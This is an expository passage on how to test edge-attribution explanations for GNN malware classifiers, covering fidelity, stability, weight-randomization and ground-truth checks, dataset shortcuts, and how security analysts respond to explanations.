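The mixture-of-experts paper and the consistency study both use ordinary fidelity, with no partial removal and no fine-tuning on damaged graphs. Higgins and colleagues come closer to a remedy because they train their second GCN on the selected parts of programs. But they test it by keeping only a tenth of those parts or removing a tenth, so its test inputs are unfamiliar again.

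A malware study could train the detector with random edge deletions from the start, which would avoid the mismatch between the original classifier and a retrained copy. Researchers would then explain and test the same detector that analysts use, and its training would have included moderately damaged graphs. The study would need to delete whole neighbourhoods as well as scattered edges, and check that accuracy on intact programs didn't suffer. Such training might also make the detector rely on the code inside the blocks and largely ignore the edges, in which case low fidelity scores for every edge ranking would be correct.

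## What other checks are there on an edge attribution?

Fidelity tests remove edges and measure how the prediction changes. Researchers can also check an attribution by making small random changes to the graph, repeating the explanation, switching explainers, scrambling the network's weights, or comparing the result with a known answer. These checks are better at exposing a bad attribution than at confirming a good one. One of them gives reason to doubt an explainer that did well in the malware fidelity tests.

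### Small random changes to the graph

Two disassemblers rarely recover exactly the same CFG from a large program. If a few missing edges produced a completely different explanation, an analyst would have little reason to trust either one.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues test for this in the consistency study. They make 20 altered copies of each graph, ten by removing random blocks and ten by removing random edges. From a graph with $n$ blocks or edges, they remove

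$$\lceil \log n + 0.01\,n \rceil.$$

If the logarithm is natural, the test removes 672 of the 66,034 edges in an average BODMAS graph, just over 1%. It removes six edges from a graph with 100, so small programs lose a larger share of their edges.

A copy counts only if the classifier gives it the same label as the original and its pooled vector $h_G$ stays close to the original's. The paper states the second condition as a cosine similarity below a threshold, which the team varied from 0.01 to 0.03. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so this condition would keep only copies whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to the original's or point away from it. The condition makes sense only as a cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. Copies that pass then have a similarity above 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the threshold.

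The study measures consistency by the spread of the fidelity scores over the valid copies $G'_i$:

$$\Delta^{+} = \max_i \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}(G'_i) - \min_i \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}(G'_i),$$

and likewise $\Delta^{-}$ for Fidelity−. Smaller values count as more consistent. On the study's charts, the spread is generally narrow for Fidelity+ and somewhat wider for Fidelity−. Shokouhinejad and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reasonably stable, particularly those from the gradient methods.

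This measure doesn't compare the edges themselves. If a program contains ten copies of the decoding loop, an explainer could pick a different one for each altered graph and get the same fidelity. The spread would be zero even though the analyst would have ten different explanations. An explainer whose top edges never affect the prediction would also have zero spread, because its Fidelity+ would be 0 on every altered graph.

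A smaller problem is that the filters can leave programs with different numbers of valid copies. The gap between a maximum and a minimum tends to grow with the number of values, so a program with three valid copies will usually look more stable than one with twenty. The paper doesn't report how many copies passed the filters.

A more direct test would compare the selected edges, counting only those present in both graphs. Removing 672 random edges takes about 34 from an explanation of 3,302, so even a perfectly stable explainer can't return the same list. But a changed explanation isn't always a fault. Rathee and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose the perturbations, since a random change can alter part of the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose a classifier needs either the decoding loop or an encryption routine. If the perturbation breaks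 the loop, the encryption routine keeps the prediction the same, and a faithful explanation has to switch from the loop to the routine. The alternative Rathee and colleagues propose randomizes only the features outside the explanation.

Passing a stability test shows that an explanation doesn't depend on accidents of one disassembly, but not that it depends on the classifier. An explainer that always chose the edges nearest the program's entry point would also be very stable. In a 2025 overview of their work, Shokouhinejad and colleagues credit RankFusion and GEC, taken together, with stable and faithful explanations. However, the consistency study describes only an accuracy comparison for RankFusion, with no stability result.

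### Repeated runs and different explainers

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses "consistency" in another sense, to mean that an explainer should give the same explanation every time it runs on the same input. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask and can fail this test. In one example, a GNN labelled as positive a review predicting that a film would win no Academy Awards but would win some hearts. GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" on its first run and "win academy awards" on its second, which comes from the negative half of the sentence.

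Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the explainer's objective, which is only to find a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Many subgraphs can do that, some of them because they are unlike anything in the training data. Their remedy also requires the classifier's internal vectors for the subgraph to resemble those for the whole graph. This should exclude subgraphs that produce the right label through a different computation. It may not help with ten copies of one routine, whose vectors could be nearly identical.

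To measure agreement between two explanations with edge sets $A$ and $B$, one can use their overlap,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

or the structural Hamming distance, which for two subgraphs of the same graph is the number of edges that appear in one set but not in the other. Both depend heavily on the budget. Two random 5% selections from an average BODMAS graph share about 165 edges, an overlap of 0.026. At a budget of 50%, two random selections already have an overlap of about one third. The Hamming distance can be misleading in a different way if a study divides it by the size of the graph. Two 5% explanations with no edge in common differ on only 10% of the graph's edges, which could pass for 90% agreement.

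Saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients involve no random choices, so they give the same edge scores on every run. GNNExplainer does too with a fixed random seed. Perfect agreement between runs is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, although poor agreement is a good reason to distrust any single run.

For integrated gradients, repeating the calculation with more steps is more useful. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, a tool for inspecting GNN models of weather and oceans, compared scores from a given number of steps with scores from twice as many. They also checked whether the scores added up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input, as they should. On the 50 predictions with the largest errors, the scores from four steps added up to a median of 96% of that change. The shortfall sometimes exceeded 5%, and they suggest eight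 steps for users with a graphics processor. A malware study could run the same check by comparing the sum of the edge scores with the difference in output between the full graph and the graph without edges.

Agreement between different explainers is harder to interpret. Explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the earlier example of two redundant edges showed. They can also agree because they share a weakness. If the three gradient methods all hold the node degrees fixed, their rankings may match closely, but they will all miss the effect of an edge on those degrees. Agreement between integrated gradients and a search method such as SubgraphX would be stronger evidence, because the two methods have less in common.

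For one malicious program, the consistency study shows the top 5% of edges under integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and RankFusion side by side, but it doesn't report how much these sets overlap. RankFusion already compares the two explainers' ranks for every edge, so Shokouhinejad and colleagues could have reported the share of edges on which the explainers roughly agree without running them again.

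### Randomizing the network's weights

An attribution that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing trained weights with random ones and explaining the same input again. It randomizes all the weights at once, one layer after another until no trained weights remain, or a single layer while the others stay trained. For the linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. If an explainer's scores barely change, they can't depend much on training.

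A related test retrains the network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes both tests and lists guided backpropagation among the methods found to be independent of the model's parameters and training data. This is a concern for the malware results, where guided backpropagation had high fidelity and supplied half of RankFusion. The finding comes from image networks, so it may not hold for the edges of a GCN. But high fidelity doesn't show that an attribution depends on what the model learned, because edges whose removal would disrupt almost any network, trained or not, can score well in a deletion test.

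Some of this is expected from the GCN formula, because the gradient for an edge contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. This factor is 1/2 for an edge between two blocks of degree 2 and 1/10 between two blocks of degree 10. Other things being equal, the first edge gets five times the score of the second, whatever the weights. Part of every gradient ranking on a GCN therefore comes from the shape of the graph.

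The test has to allow for similarities of this kind. Lucatelli and colleagues did so in a test on a GNN weather model. They randomized all its weights, with five different seeds, and compared the explanations in four ways:

- the trained model's with each random model's;
- the random models' with one another;
- the trained model's with the input itself;
- the random models' with the input.

For a forecast during Hurricane Laura, the trained model's explanations always resembled the random models' explanations less than the random models' explanations resembled each other. The result was similar for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. Lucatelli and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients does fairly well on this test, although earlier work had rated it poorly. The comparison between random models is needed to interpret the result, because a correlation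 of 0.4 between trained and random explanations would be a good sign if the random models' explanations correlated at 0.8 with each other, but a bad sign if they correlated at 0.4.

The comparison with the input was more mixed. The spatial patterns of the explanations were almost unrelated to the input, but the ranking of the variables was related to how large their values were. The team then removed each of the 166 input fields in turn. The change in the forecast tracked the integrated gradients scores much better than it tracked the size of the input.

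These scores belonged to weather variables at points on a map, not to edges, and the test did not include guided backpropagation. The malware studies covered here do not report weight randomization. It would take little compute with gradient methods, because the random networks need no training. GNNExplainer would also need a comparison between two runs on the trained network. If the scores from those runs hardly correlate, a low correlation with scores from a random network would not show that the explanation depends on the trained weights.

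Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good attribution should be sensitive to the weights, but argues that methods can fail for other reasons. It cites evidence that the same method can perform very differently on a different task or model. On a CFG, for example, a block with a very small feature vector sends a very small first-layer message under almost any weights, so a correct explainer may rank that block's edges low for both the trained and the random network.

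An explainer can pass the test and still give worthless scores. For example, one that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would give completely different scores for every network.

### Patterns planted in the data

Researchers often build a dataset around a known pattern, such as a house-shaped motif, and count how many of its edges the explainer finds. They know which pattern determines the label, but the network may predict the label in another way. Faber and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes the pitfalls they identify. A network may predict one class by default and detect only signs of the other, it may need only part of the pattern, or it may be too poorly trained to use the pattern at all. In each case a faithful explainer gets a lower score. Conversely,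 a trivial rule such as "choose the nearest neighbours" can score well by finding the pattern without using the network. Faber and colleagues offer three benchmarks, infection, community and saturation, that are meant to avoid these problems.

Some classifiers do learn to recognize only one class and give the other as a default answer. *DT+GNN* (2022) builds a GNN out of decision trees to make its rules readable. On a task with houses and cycles, the model learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations for houses matched the planted motif and those for cycles did not, although the cycle explanations were no less faithful to the model. *L2XGNN* (2022) found almost the reverse in another network trained on BA-2Motifs, whose correct predictions were mostly associated with the cycle. A malware classifier could likewise learn the signs of benign software and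 call everything else malicious, and then no code in a malicious program would be the correct explanation for its classification.

High accuracy doesn't show that a GNN has learned the intended motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN with 99.64% accuracy on a dataset of planted motifs. When the team replaced one motif, House-X, with eight similar ones, the network still assigned many of the altered graphs to the House-X class. It had learned a looser rule that happened to work on the test set.

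An evaluator must therefore confirm that the model relies on the pattern before grading the explainer. Rathee and colleagues do this for node classification by connecting nodes that the model mislabels to training nodes with the correct label. They call these added edges decoys. They then retrain the model and grade the explainer only on the nodes whose labels have become correct. Precision is the share of the explanation that consists of decoys, and recall is the share of the decoys that the explanation contains. A corrected label is evidence that the model used the decoys, but not proof, because retraining alone can correct some labels. Retraining once without the decoys would show how many.

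For malware, one could insert a small routine into the malicious training programs, train a classifier, and run it on several versions of each test program:

1. the program without the routine;
2. the program with the routine;
3. the program with an unrelated routine of the same size;
4. the program with the planted blocks but different edges between them.

If the second version changes the prediction and the third doesn't, the classifier uses the routine. If the fourth version changes the prediction as much as the second does, the classifier recognises the code in the blocks, and there is no reason to expect the original edges to score highly.

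The choice of measure also matters. With 20 planted edges in an average benign graph, a 5% explanation contains about 759 edges, so precision can't exceed 2.6% even if the explainer finds all 20. Rank is more informative, but it can make an explainer look better than it is. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), saliency ranked a true node first every time on a synthetic dataset called Needle, but only 27.4% of its total score fell on the true nodes. An analyst could have relied on the top result but would have been misled by reading the scores as shares of the evidence.

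Even a confirmed result applies only to the network trained on planted data. It shows that the explainer can find a strong, compact signal in that kind of model, but the evidence that a deployed detector uses may be weak and spread out.

### Attempts at a known answer for malware

Nobody has a list of the edges a real malware classifier should use. Saqib, Fung and colleagues note this in *GAGE* and validate their explainer on molecules instead.

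GAGE is a genetic algorithm that represents each candidate explanation as a list of edges. It combines and mutates the candidates over many generations and keeps those whose classifier probabilities are closest to those of the whole graph. It therefore searches directly for a sufficient subgraph but does not test whether the edges are necessary. The dataset contained 1,799 malicious files from six families and 612 benign files, and the graphs averaged 546 blocks.

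In the molecule test on MUTAG, GAGE highlighted carbon and oxygen atoms in the harmless compounds and chlorine and hydrogen atoms in the mutagenic ones. Saqib and colleagues count this as a success because mutagenic compounds can contain halogens such as chlorine. But carbon and hydrogen are in nearly every organic molecule, and the team did not first check whether their classifier relied on chlorine. Many papers treat a nitro group (NO₂) as the correct explanation for MUTAG, which is also doubtful, because *DT+GNN* points out that every molecule in the dataset has one. It adds that several papers confuse MUTAG with the Mutagenicity dataset. A good result on molecules is also weak evidence about explanations of a different network trained on programs.

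On malware, Saqib and colleagues report a "robustness score" of 92.67% for GAGE and 61.82% for CFGExplainer. The score measures how much explanations differ between malware families, not how stable each explanation is. The researchers describe each explanation by a dozen features, such as its edge count and average degree, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two groups of data points, for each pair of families. The calculation doesn't use the classifier, so an explainer that returned a star-shaped subgraph for every Emotet sample and a chain for every Firseria sample would score very well.

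The figures aren't really percentages either, since some values in the table are close to 2. Most of those values occur where a single explanation represents each family. Under a common form of MMD, 2 is the largest possible distance between two single points, so a value near 2 only means that two subgraphs are very different. Two subgraphs from the same family might be just as different, which a comparison within families would have tested. The averages also cover just one to five explanations per family, and the columns for four and five are identical in every row.

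Saqib and colleagues also read the selected code. They found XOR operations, rotations inside loops and hard-coded values in the malware, and exception handling and security cookies in the benign programs. Some of these features fit known malware techniques, but others on their list, such as frequent `mov` instructions and conditional jumps, are common in any compiled program. They did not label the code before seeing the explanations, and they did not compare it with code that GAGE had rejected. If XOR loops are equally common in the rejected blocks, finding them in the selected blocks is not evidence for the explanation.

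In *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) try to connect explanations to known behaviour. Their method, SubMatch, first explains the classifier's correct predictions on the training programs, extracts a connected subgraph from each program with GEC, and runs the classifier on that subgraph alone. If the label stays the same, SubMatch stores the subgraph as a "verified" malicious or benign prototype. It then searches for these prototypes in each new program that the classifier labels malicious. A block scores +1 for every malicious prototype it matches and −1 for every benign one, but a single malicious match cancels all the benign ones.

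"Verified" here means only that the same classifier gives the prototype the expected label. No analyst checked what the prototypes do. If the classifier relied on one compiler's start-up code to detect malware, that code could become a verified malicious prototype. Malicious prototypes would also pass the check very easily if the classifier tended to label any small fragment malicious.

The experiments used 115 malicious and 320 benign programs, with 23 of the malicious ones in the test set. When both the structure and the block vectors had to match exactly, SubMatch found prototypes in at most 16 of the 23, and all the matches were with malicious prototypes. This is mildly encouraging, because code that occurs in every program should have matched benign prototypes too. But the benign prototypes are only the fragments an explainer selected, so searching the complete benign programs for the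 matched code would be a much stronger test. When Shokouhinejad and colleagues relaxed the condition to a cosine similarity of 0.9 between block vectors, some blocks matched both kinds of prototype. A block that matched one malicious prototype and fifty benign ones would then have a score of +1.

The choice between integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency made no significant difference to the number of matches. The three explainers may have selected much the same code. Almost any fragment of a malicious program may also match other samples of the same family, because they share so much code. Running random connected subgraphs through the same verification would help to distinguish between these explanations.

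Labels from analysts would improve on all of this, but they would mainly measure plausibility. Rathee and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for agreement with human reasons, since the model may base its prediction on something else. If an explainer misses the code that an analyst marked as malicious, either the explainer is wrong or the classifier never used that code. Removing the marked code and running the classifier again would help show which, provided the edited graph still resembles a real program. Researchers with source code could do this more cleanly by compiling the program with and without the malicious routine, which gives two complete programs with a known difference.

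## How can a high-scoring explanation mislead a malware analyst?

An edge ranking can pass every fidelity test and still mislead a malware analyst, because these tests compare the ranking with the classifier, while the analyst wants to know about the program. The classifier may have learned the wrong thing, and analysts can easily misread even a faithful explanation of a good classifier.

### Shortcuts in the dataset

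Higgins and colleagues took every benign program from DikeDataset and every malicious one from PMML. A network that had only learned to recognise programs from DikeDataset would classify every program correctly, in both the training and test sets. A faithful explanation would highlight whatever marks a program as part of that collection.

The mixture-of-experts study by Shokouhinejad and colleagues has the same problem, and its BODMAS graphs average about seven times as many blocks as its benign ones. Averages can exaggerate such a gap because program sizes are very uneven. In a thesis on function call graphs, Dvorak (2020) found a mean of 112 functions per file but a median of 12. If a few enormous programs account for most of the BODMAS average, size is a poor way to distinguish the other BODMAS programs from benign ones. Publishing the median block counts would help to establish whether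 this is the case.

A network's readout determines whether it can use graph size. Mean pooling divides by the number of blocks, so size has no direct effect. In the classifier that Herath and colleagues trained, the dense layer receives the empty nodes that pad small graphs, which makes size easy to detect. In the mixture of experts, one expert takes the maximum over the blocks, but the printed formula first multiplies each block's vector by a weight, and these weights are equal and add up to 1. If the software follows this formula, size directly affects the result, and the same strongest block would give a value one-seventh as large in an average BODMAS graph as in an average benign one.

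A tester can isolate the effect of size by giving the classifier several separate copies of one benign graph as a single input. Each block keeps its features, neighbours and degree, so message passing gives it the same vector as before, and only the number of blocks changes. Seven copies of the average benign graph have about 63,400 blocks, almost exactly the BODMAS average. If the prediction changes from benign to malicious, the classifier is using size.

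Higgins and colleagues write that explanation subgraphs can help to confirm that a prediction isn't spurious. That works for a shortcut found in a particular piece of code, such as start-up code, because an analyst may recognise it. If the classifier relies on size, which has no location, the explainer still has to divide the credit among individual edges, so the analyst will see some piece of code at the top of the list and nothing about size.

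Testing whether a classifier relies on other traces of how its dataset was collected requires programs from outside that dataset. The best mixture-of-experts model mislabelled about 14% of its benign test programs. If that rate were far higher on benign programs from another source, the model would probably have learned features peculiar to DikeDataset.

Taking both classes from one source helps, but it doesn't remove every shortcut. Dvorak collected 6.6 million files from ThreatGrid, a malware-analysis service, then dropped the files his disassembler couldn't process and the graphs containing only one single-instruction function.

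| | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Files collected | 873,923 | 5,695,319 |
| Disassembled successfully | 712,576 | 5,533,885 |
| Left after removing single-instruction graphs | 466,576 | 5,444,174 |

Data preparation removed nearly half of the legitimate files but less than 5% of the malicious ones. Single-instruction graphs, which usually came from programs that only call a virtual machine, made up about a third of the disassembled legitimate files and under 2% of the malicious ones. If these graphs had not been filtered out, a classifier could have learned to call any such graph legitimate, but removing them left an unusual selection of legitimate programs. A malware study should therefore report how many files of each class it loses at every step.

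Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, measured shortcuts in two detectors that read the raw bytes of a Windows program instead of a graph. They applied integrated gradients to 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven categories, and 210 benign ones from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. For each region of a file, they calculated its share of the squared attributions:

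| Detector and class | Code section | Slack bytes | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% |

On benign files, slack bytes accounted for nearly as much of BBDNN's attribution as the code did. Slack bytes are unused space that the compiler leaves between sections. Neither they nor the DOS header, which remains only for compatibility with old systems, should matter to a malware detector.

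These shares are only suggestive. Squaring gives a few very large values most of the weight, and Perasso and colleagues note that large sections collect more attribution than small ones. The benign files also came from a single operating system, whose compiler settings may be unusual. A more direct test would be to overwrite the slack bytes and run the detector again. The program should work as before, so a changed label would show that the detector relies on those bytes.

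A control flow graph contains no slack bytes or headers, so a GNN can't learn shortcuts from them. It can still learn patterns the compiler leaves in the code.

Experts don't always recognise a shortcut. *SoK* (2022), a study of explanations in security analytics, describes a neural network that detected malicious PDF files with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers showed an expert the features ranked highest by SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. The expert found `author_dot`, among others, interesting because they had never considered it a sign of malware. It may be a real sign, or it may only reflect how someone assembled the collection of PDFs. Testing the feature on PDFs from another source would help to show which.

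### Edge scores when the code in the blocks decided

Edge attributions direct an analyst to control flow even if the classifier relied on the code inside the blocks. Suppose the two loop edges of the decoding program score highest, but the classifier would have recognised the `xor` in block C anywhere in the program. The analyst may then write a detection rule for loops of this shape, although the classifier relied on a single instruction.

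Deleting all the edges is the obvious test, but it isolates every block and changes every degree in a GCN. Rewiring the graph is less disruptive. The tester picks two edges, such as the one from C to B and the one from E to F, and swaps their targets, so that C now leads to F and E leads to B. Every block keeps its features and its number of incoming and outgoing edges, but some blocks have new neighbours. Thousands of such swaps scramble the control flow. (If the classifier merges opposite edges into one connection, the tester should swap the merged connections, because otherwise the degrees can still change.)

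The opposite test keeps the edges and gives every block the same features, for instance the average over the training set. Together, the two tests can show what the classifier needs. The accuracies below are invented, for a classifier that is 94% accurate on intact programs:

| Rewired edges, original features | Original edges, identical features | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 60% | The code in the blocks decides |
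| 60% | 93% | The connections decide |
| 93% | 93% | Either is enough, or the classifier uses something else, such as size |
| 60% | 60% | Both are necessary, or the altered graphs are too unfamiliar |

High accuracy after edge swaps is easier to interpret than low accuracy. If the predictions stay the same after thousands of swaps, the particular connections can hardly matter, and an edge ranking is the wrong kind of explanation. Attributions on the block features, summed within each block, would be a better guide. If the predictions change, the cause may be distribution shift.

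Dvorak suggests comparing a classifier's performance on two groups of files in his data, which leaves the graphs intact. Files in the first group have a few functions with many instructions each, so the classifier has to rely on the features of each function. Files in the second group have many functions with only a few instructions each, which tests whether the classifier can use the structure. A model that does well on the first group and badly on the second probably makes little use of the edges, although the groups may differ in other ways too.

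### Explanations too large to read

The top 5% of edges in an average BODMAS graph is about 3,300 edges. At ten seconds a block, an analyst could need over 18 hours to read the blocks they join if the edges are scattered, and about nine hours if they are connected. In half an hour, the analyst could read 180 blocks, or 0.3% of the program.

The analyst will therefore read only a small part of the explanation that the researchers tested. The fidelity of the top 3,300 edges doesn't apply to the top 100, because the edges that changed the prediction might all rank below 500th. The fidelity curves by Shokouhinejad and colleagues start at 5%, so they don't cover explanations small enough for a person to read.

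Testing fixed numbers of edges, such as 20, 50 and 100, would fill this gap. If the top 100 edges do no better than 100 random ones, the evidence may be too spread out for a short explanation, and it would be better to tell the analyst that than to list edges. CFGExplainer can produce smaller selections if the user chooses a smaller step, but Herath and colleagues warn that this takes longer.

Grouping the edges by function also shortens the list, but the ranking depends on how the tool combines the scores. A function with 200 edges that score 0.01 each has a total of 2, so it ranks above a function with two edges that score 0.9 each, which has a total of 1.8. Ranking by average score reverses the order. Because totals favour long functions and averages favour short ones, researchers need to repeat the fidelity test on the functions the analyst will see.

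### Links that come from the selection rule

GEC, the connected rule of Shokouhinejad and colleagues, can also mislead an analyst through the low-scoring edges it has to include. In the seven-edge version of the decoding program, with a budget of four edges, GEC selects the two loop edges plus the edges from B to D (0.3) and from D to E (0.2). The analyst sees a program that decodes hidden code and calls it.

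The four highest-scoring edges are the two loop edges, the edge from F to G (0.8), and the edge from E to F (0.6). The last two belong to the part that lists and encrypts the user's files. An analyst who sees only the connected version may report that the program unpacks itself and miss the ransomware, even though the explainer scored the encryption higher.

The two low-scoring edges are real transfers of control and can help a reader follow the program. They mislead an analyst who takes the whole chain as evidence that the classifier recognised one behaviour. Showing each edge's score and original rank would make clear that the connectivity rule added half of the selected edges. The analyst could also delete only the connecting edges and rerun the classifier. If the prediction stays the same, there is little evidence that it depended on the chain.

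### Ordinary code that looks malicious

Herath and colleagues found several kinds of suspicious patterns in CFGExplainer's top 20% of blocks. They list "code manipulation" most often, with examples from nine of the eleven families. In this pattern, the instruction after a function call uses EAX, the register that holds the function's return value, which they interpret as a possible attempt to manipulate that value. In their example from the Bifrose family, a `mov` writes a new value to EAX after a call to the Windows function `Sleep`.

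`Sleep` pauses a program and returns no value, so there is no return value to manipulate. More likely, the compiler reused a free register. Under the usual Windows calling conventions, any function may overwrite EAX, so the compiler keeps nothing important there during a call and can reuse the register afterward. Here it holds a process handle, probably for another Windows function. This is an inference from how compilers work, and confirming it would require the rest of the program.

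Some of the other examples also have ordinary explanations. One from the Swizzor family begins with a call to `SEH_prolog`, a helper that Microsoft's compiler inserts to set up exception handling. Another is `xor eax, 0FFFFFFFFh`, which the table lists as obfuscation. It flips every bit in the register, and the widely used CRC-32 checksum ends with the same operation. Other findings are more convincing, such as `xor al, 55h` from the Hupigon family, which one would expect in a decoding loop.

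As in the GAGE study, the missing control is a count of each pattern in the blocks that the explainer rejected. If a pattern appears in ten blocks of a program, a random fifth of the program's blocks has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Finding an example in the selection is therefore weak evidence that the selection is good. Also counting the pattern in benign programs would show whether it is related to malware.

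The classifier also couldn't have detected the `Sleep` pattern, because its twelve numbers per block don't record instruction order, registers or the name of the called function. Even if it could, the pattern appears in nine of the eleven families, so it would be of limited use for telling them apart.

The same objection applies to the best example in the study. In the Ldpinch samples, Herath and colleagues found one thread that reads data from a pipe and sends it over the network, and another that receives data and writes it to the pipe. This explains well how the malware steals information, but they recognised the behaviour from the names of Windows functions, which the classifier never received. CFGExplainer may well have led them to the right blocks, but the classifier can't have classified the code as malicious for the same reason they did.

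An analyst can check for this by asking whether the classifier's input could represent the behaviour. The newer encodings by Shokouhinejad and colleagues include each instruction's operands but still have no field for function names.

### How analysts respond to explanations

Security operations centres (SOCs) are teams that monitor an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of language models in SOCs across 17 organisations, cites earlier research that found SOCs made little use of machine learning. That research attributed this to unreliable alarms and to models that could not be adequately tested for high-security environments.

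The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that people may trust an opaque system too much or too little. It also says that one of the main barriers to using explanations is that their format often doesn't match the concepts security teams work with. A ranked list of edges has this problem, since analysts usually think about files, network connections and processes.

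The survey suggests that language models could translate attributions into more familiar terms. In a system by Kaneko and colleagues, a language model explained network events using added context, and analysts judged the results more accurate and more useful than the baseline outputs. Translating edge attributions this way could make an unfaithful explanation more persuasive. A language model could probably write an equally fluent paragraph about randomly chosen edges. Researchers could test this by showing analysts paragraphs about attributed edges and about random edges without saying which is which.

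*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared explanation styles in AI assistants for security analysts and found that style affected the accuracy of users' decisions, their workload and how well their trust was calibrated. The study argues that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. For experienced analysts, it recommends explanations they can manipulate, such as counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the result.

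Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants classified intrusion alerts with the help of AI explanations and rated the AI from 1 to 7 on ten statements. Half of the statements were favourable, such as "I can trust the AI", and half were unfavourable, such as one calling it deceptive. These ratings show how people feel about an explanation, but a high rating is a bad result if the explanation is wrong.

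All of this research concerns other kinds of explanation, so it may not apply to edge attributions on control flow graphs. A study of those could give analysts programs that the classifier sometimes gets wrong, and show one group the explainer's edges, another group random edges and a third group no edges. If random edges made analysts as confident as the explainer's edges did, their confidence would be coming from the highlighting itself rather than from what the edges show about the program. The explanations would be harmful if analysts accepted more of the classifier's mistakes with them than without them.

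### The case for using explanations in triage

An unfaithful explanation can still save an analyst time. When the analyst already has good reason to think a program is malicious, the explanation only has to lead them to the malicious code, which they can then judge for themselves.

An explanation could save an analyst a lot of time. Suppose 50 of a program's 10,000 blocks contain malicious code. An analyst who reads blocks in random order will need about 196 blocks on average to find the first malicious one, which takes 33 minutes at ten seconds a block. If an explanation narrows the search to 500 blocks, 25 of them malicious, the analyst will need only about 19 blocks, or just over three minutes. But skilled analysts often start with text strings and imported functions instead of reading at random, so a fair test would compare the explanation with that approach.

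In *Guided Malware Sample Analysis based on Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that explanations can help. Their system, MalwareExpert, classifies a program from its functions and the calls between them with 97.3% accuracy. They compared the functions it highlighted with those experts had named in published malware reports. In the best case, the top 2% of functions covered all the expert-named ones within three steps.

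If a step is one call between functions, allowing three steps is generous. In a program with 1,000 functions, the top 2% is 20 functions. If each function has links to four others, an analyst can reach up to 52 more functions within three steps of any one of them. Most of the program could then be within three steps of 20 randomly chosen functions. Repeating the comparison with random functions would show how much the ranking contributed.

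The argument for triage is weaker when an analyst uses an explanation to dismiss an alert. If the highlighted code is harmless, the classifier may have raised a false alarm, but it may also have used a shortcut to flag a program that is malicious. The malicious code could then be anywhere in the blocks the analyst hasn't read.
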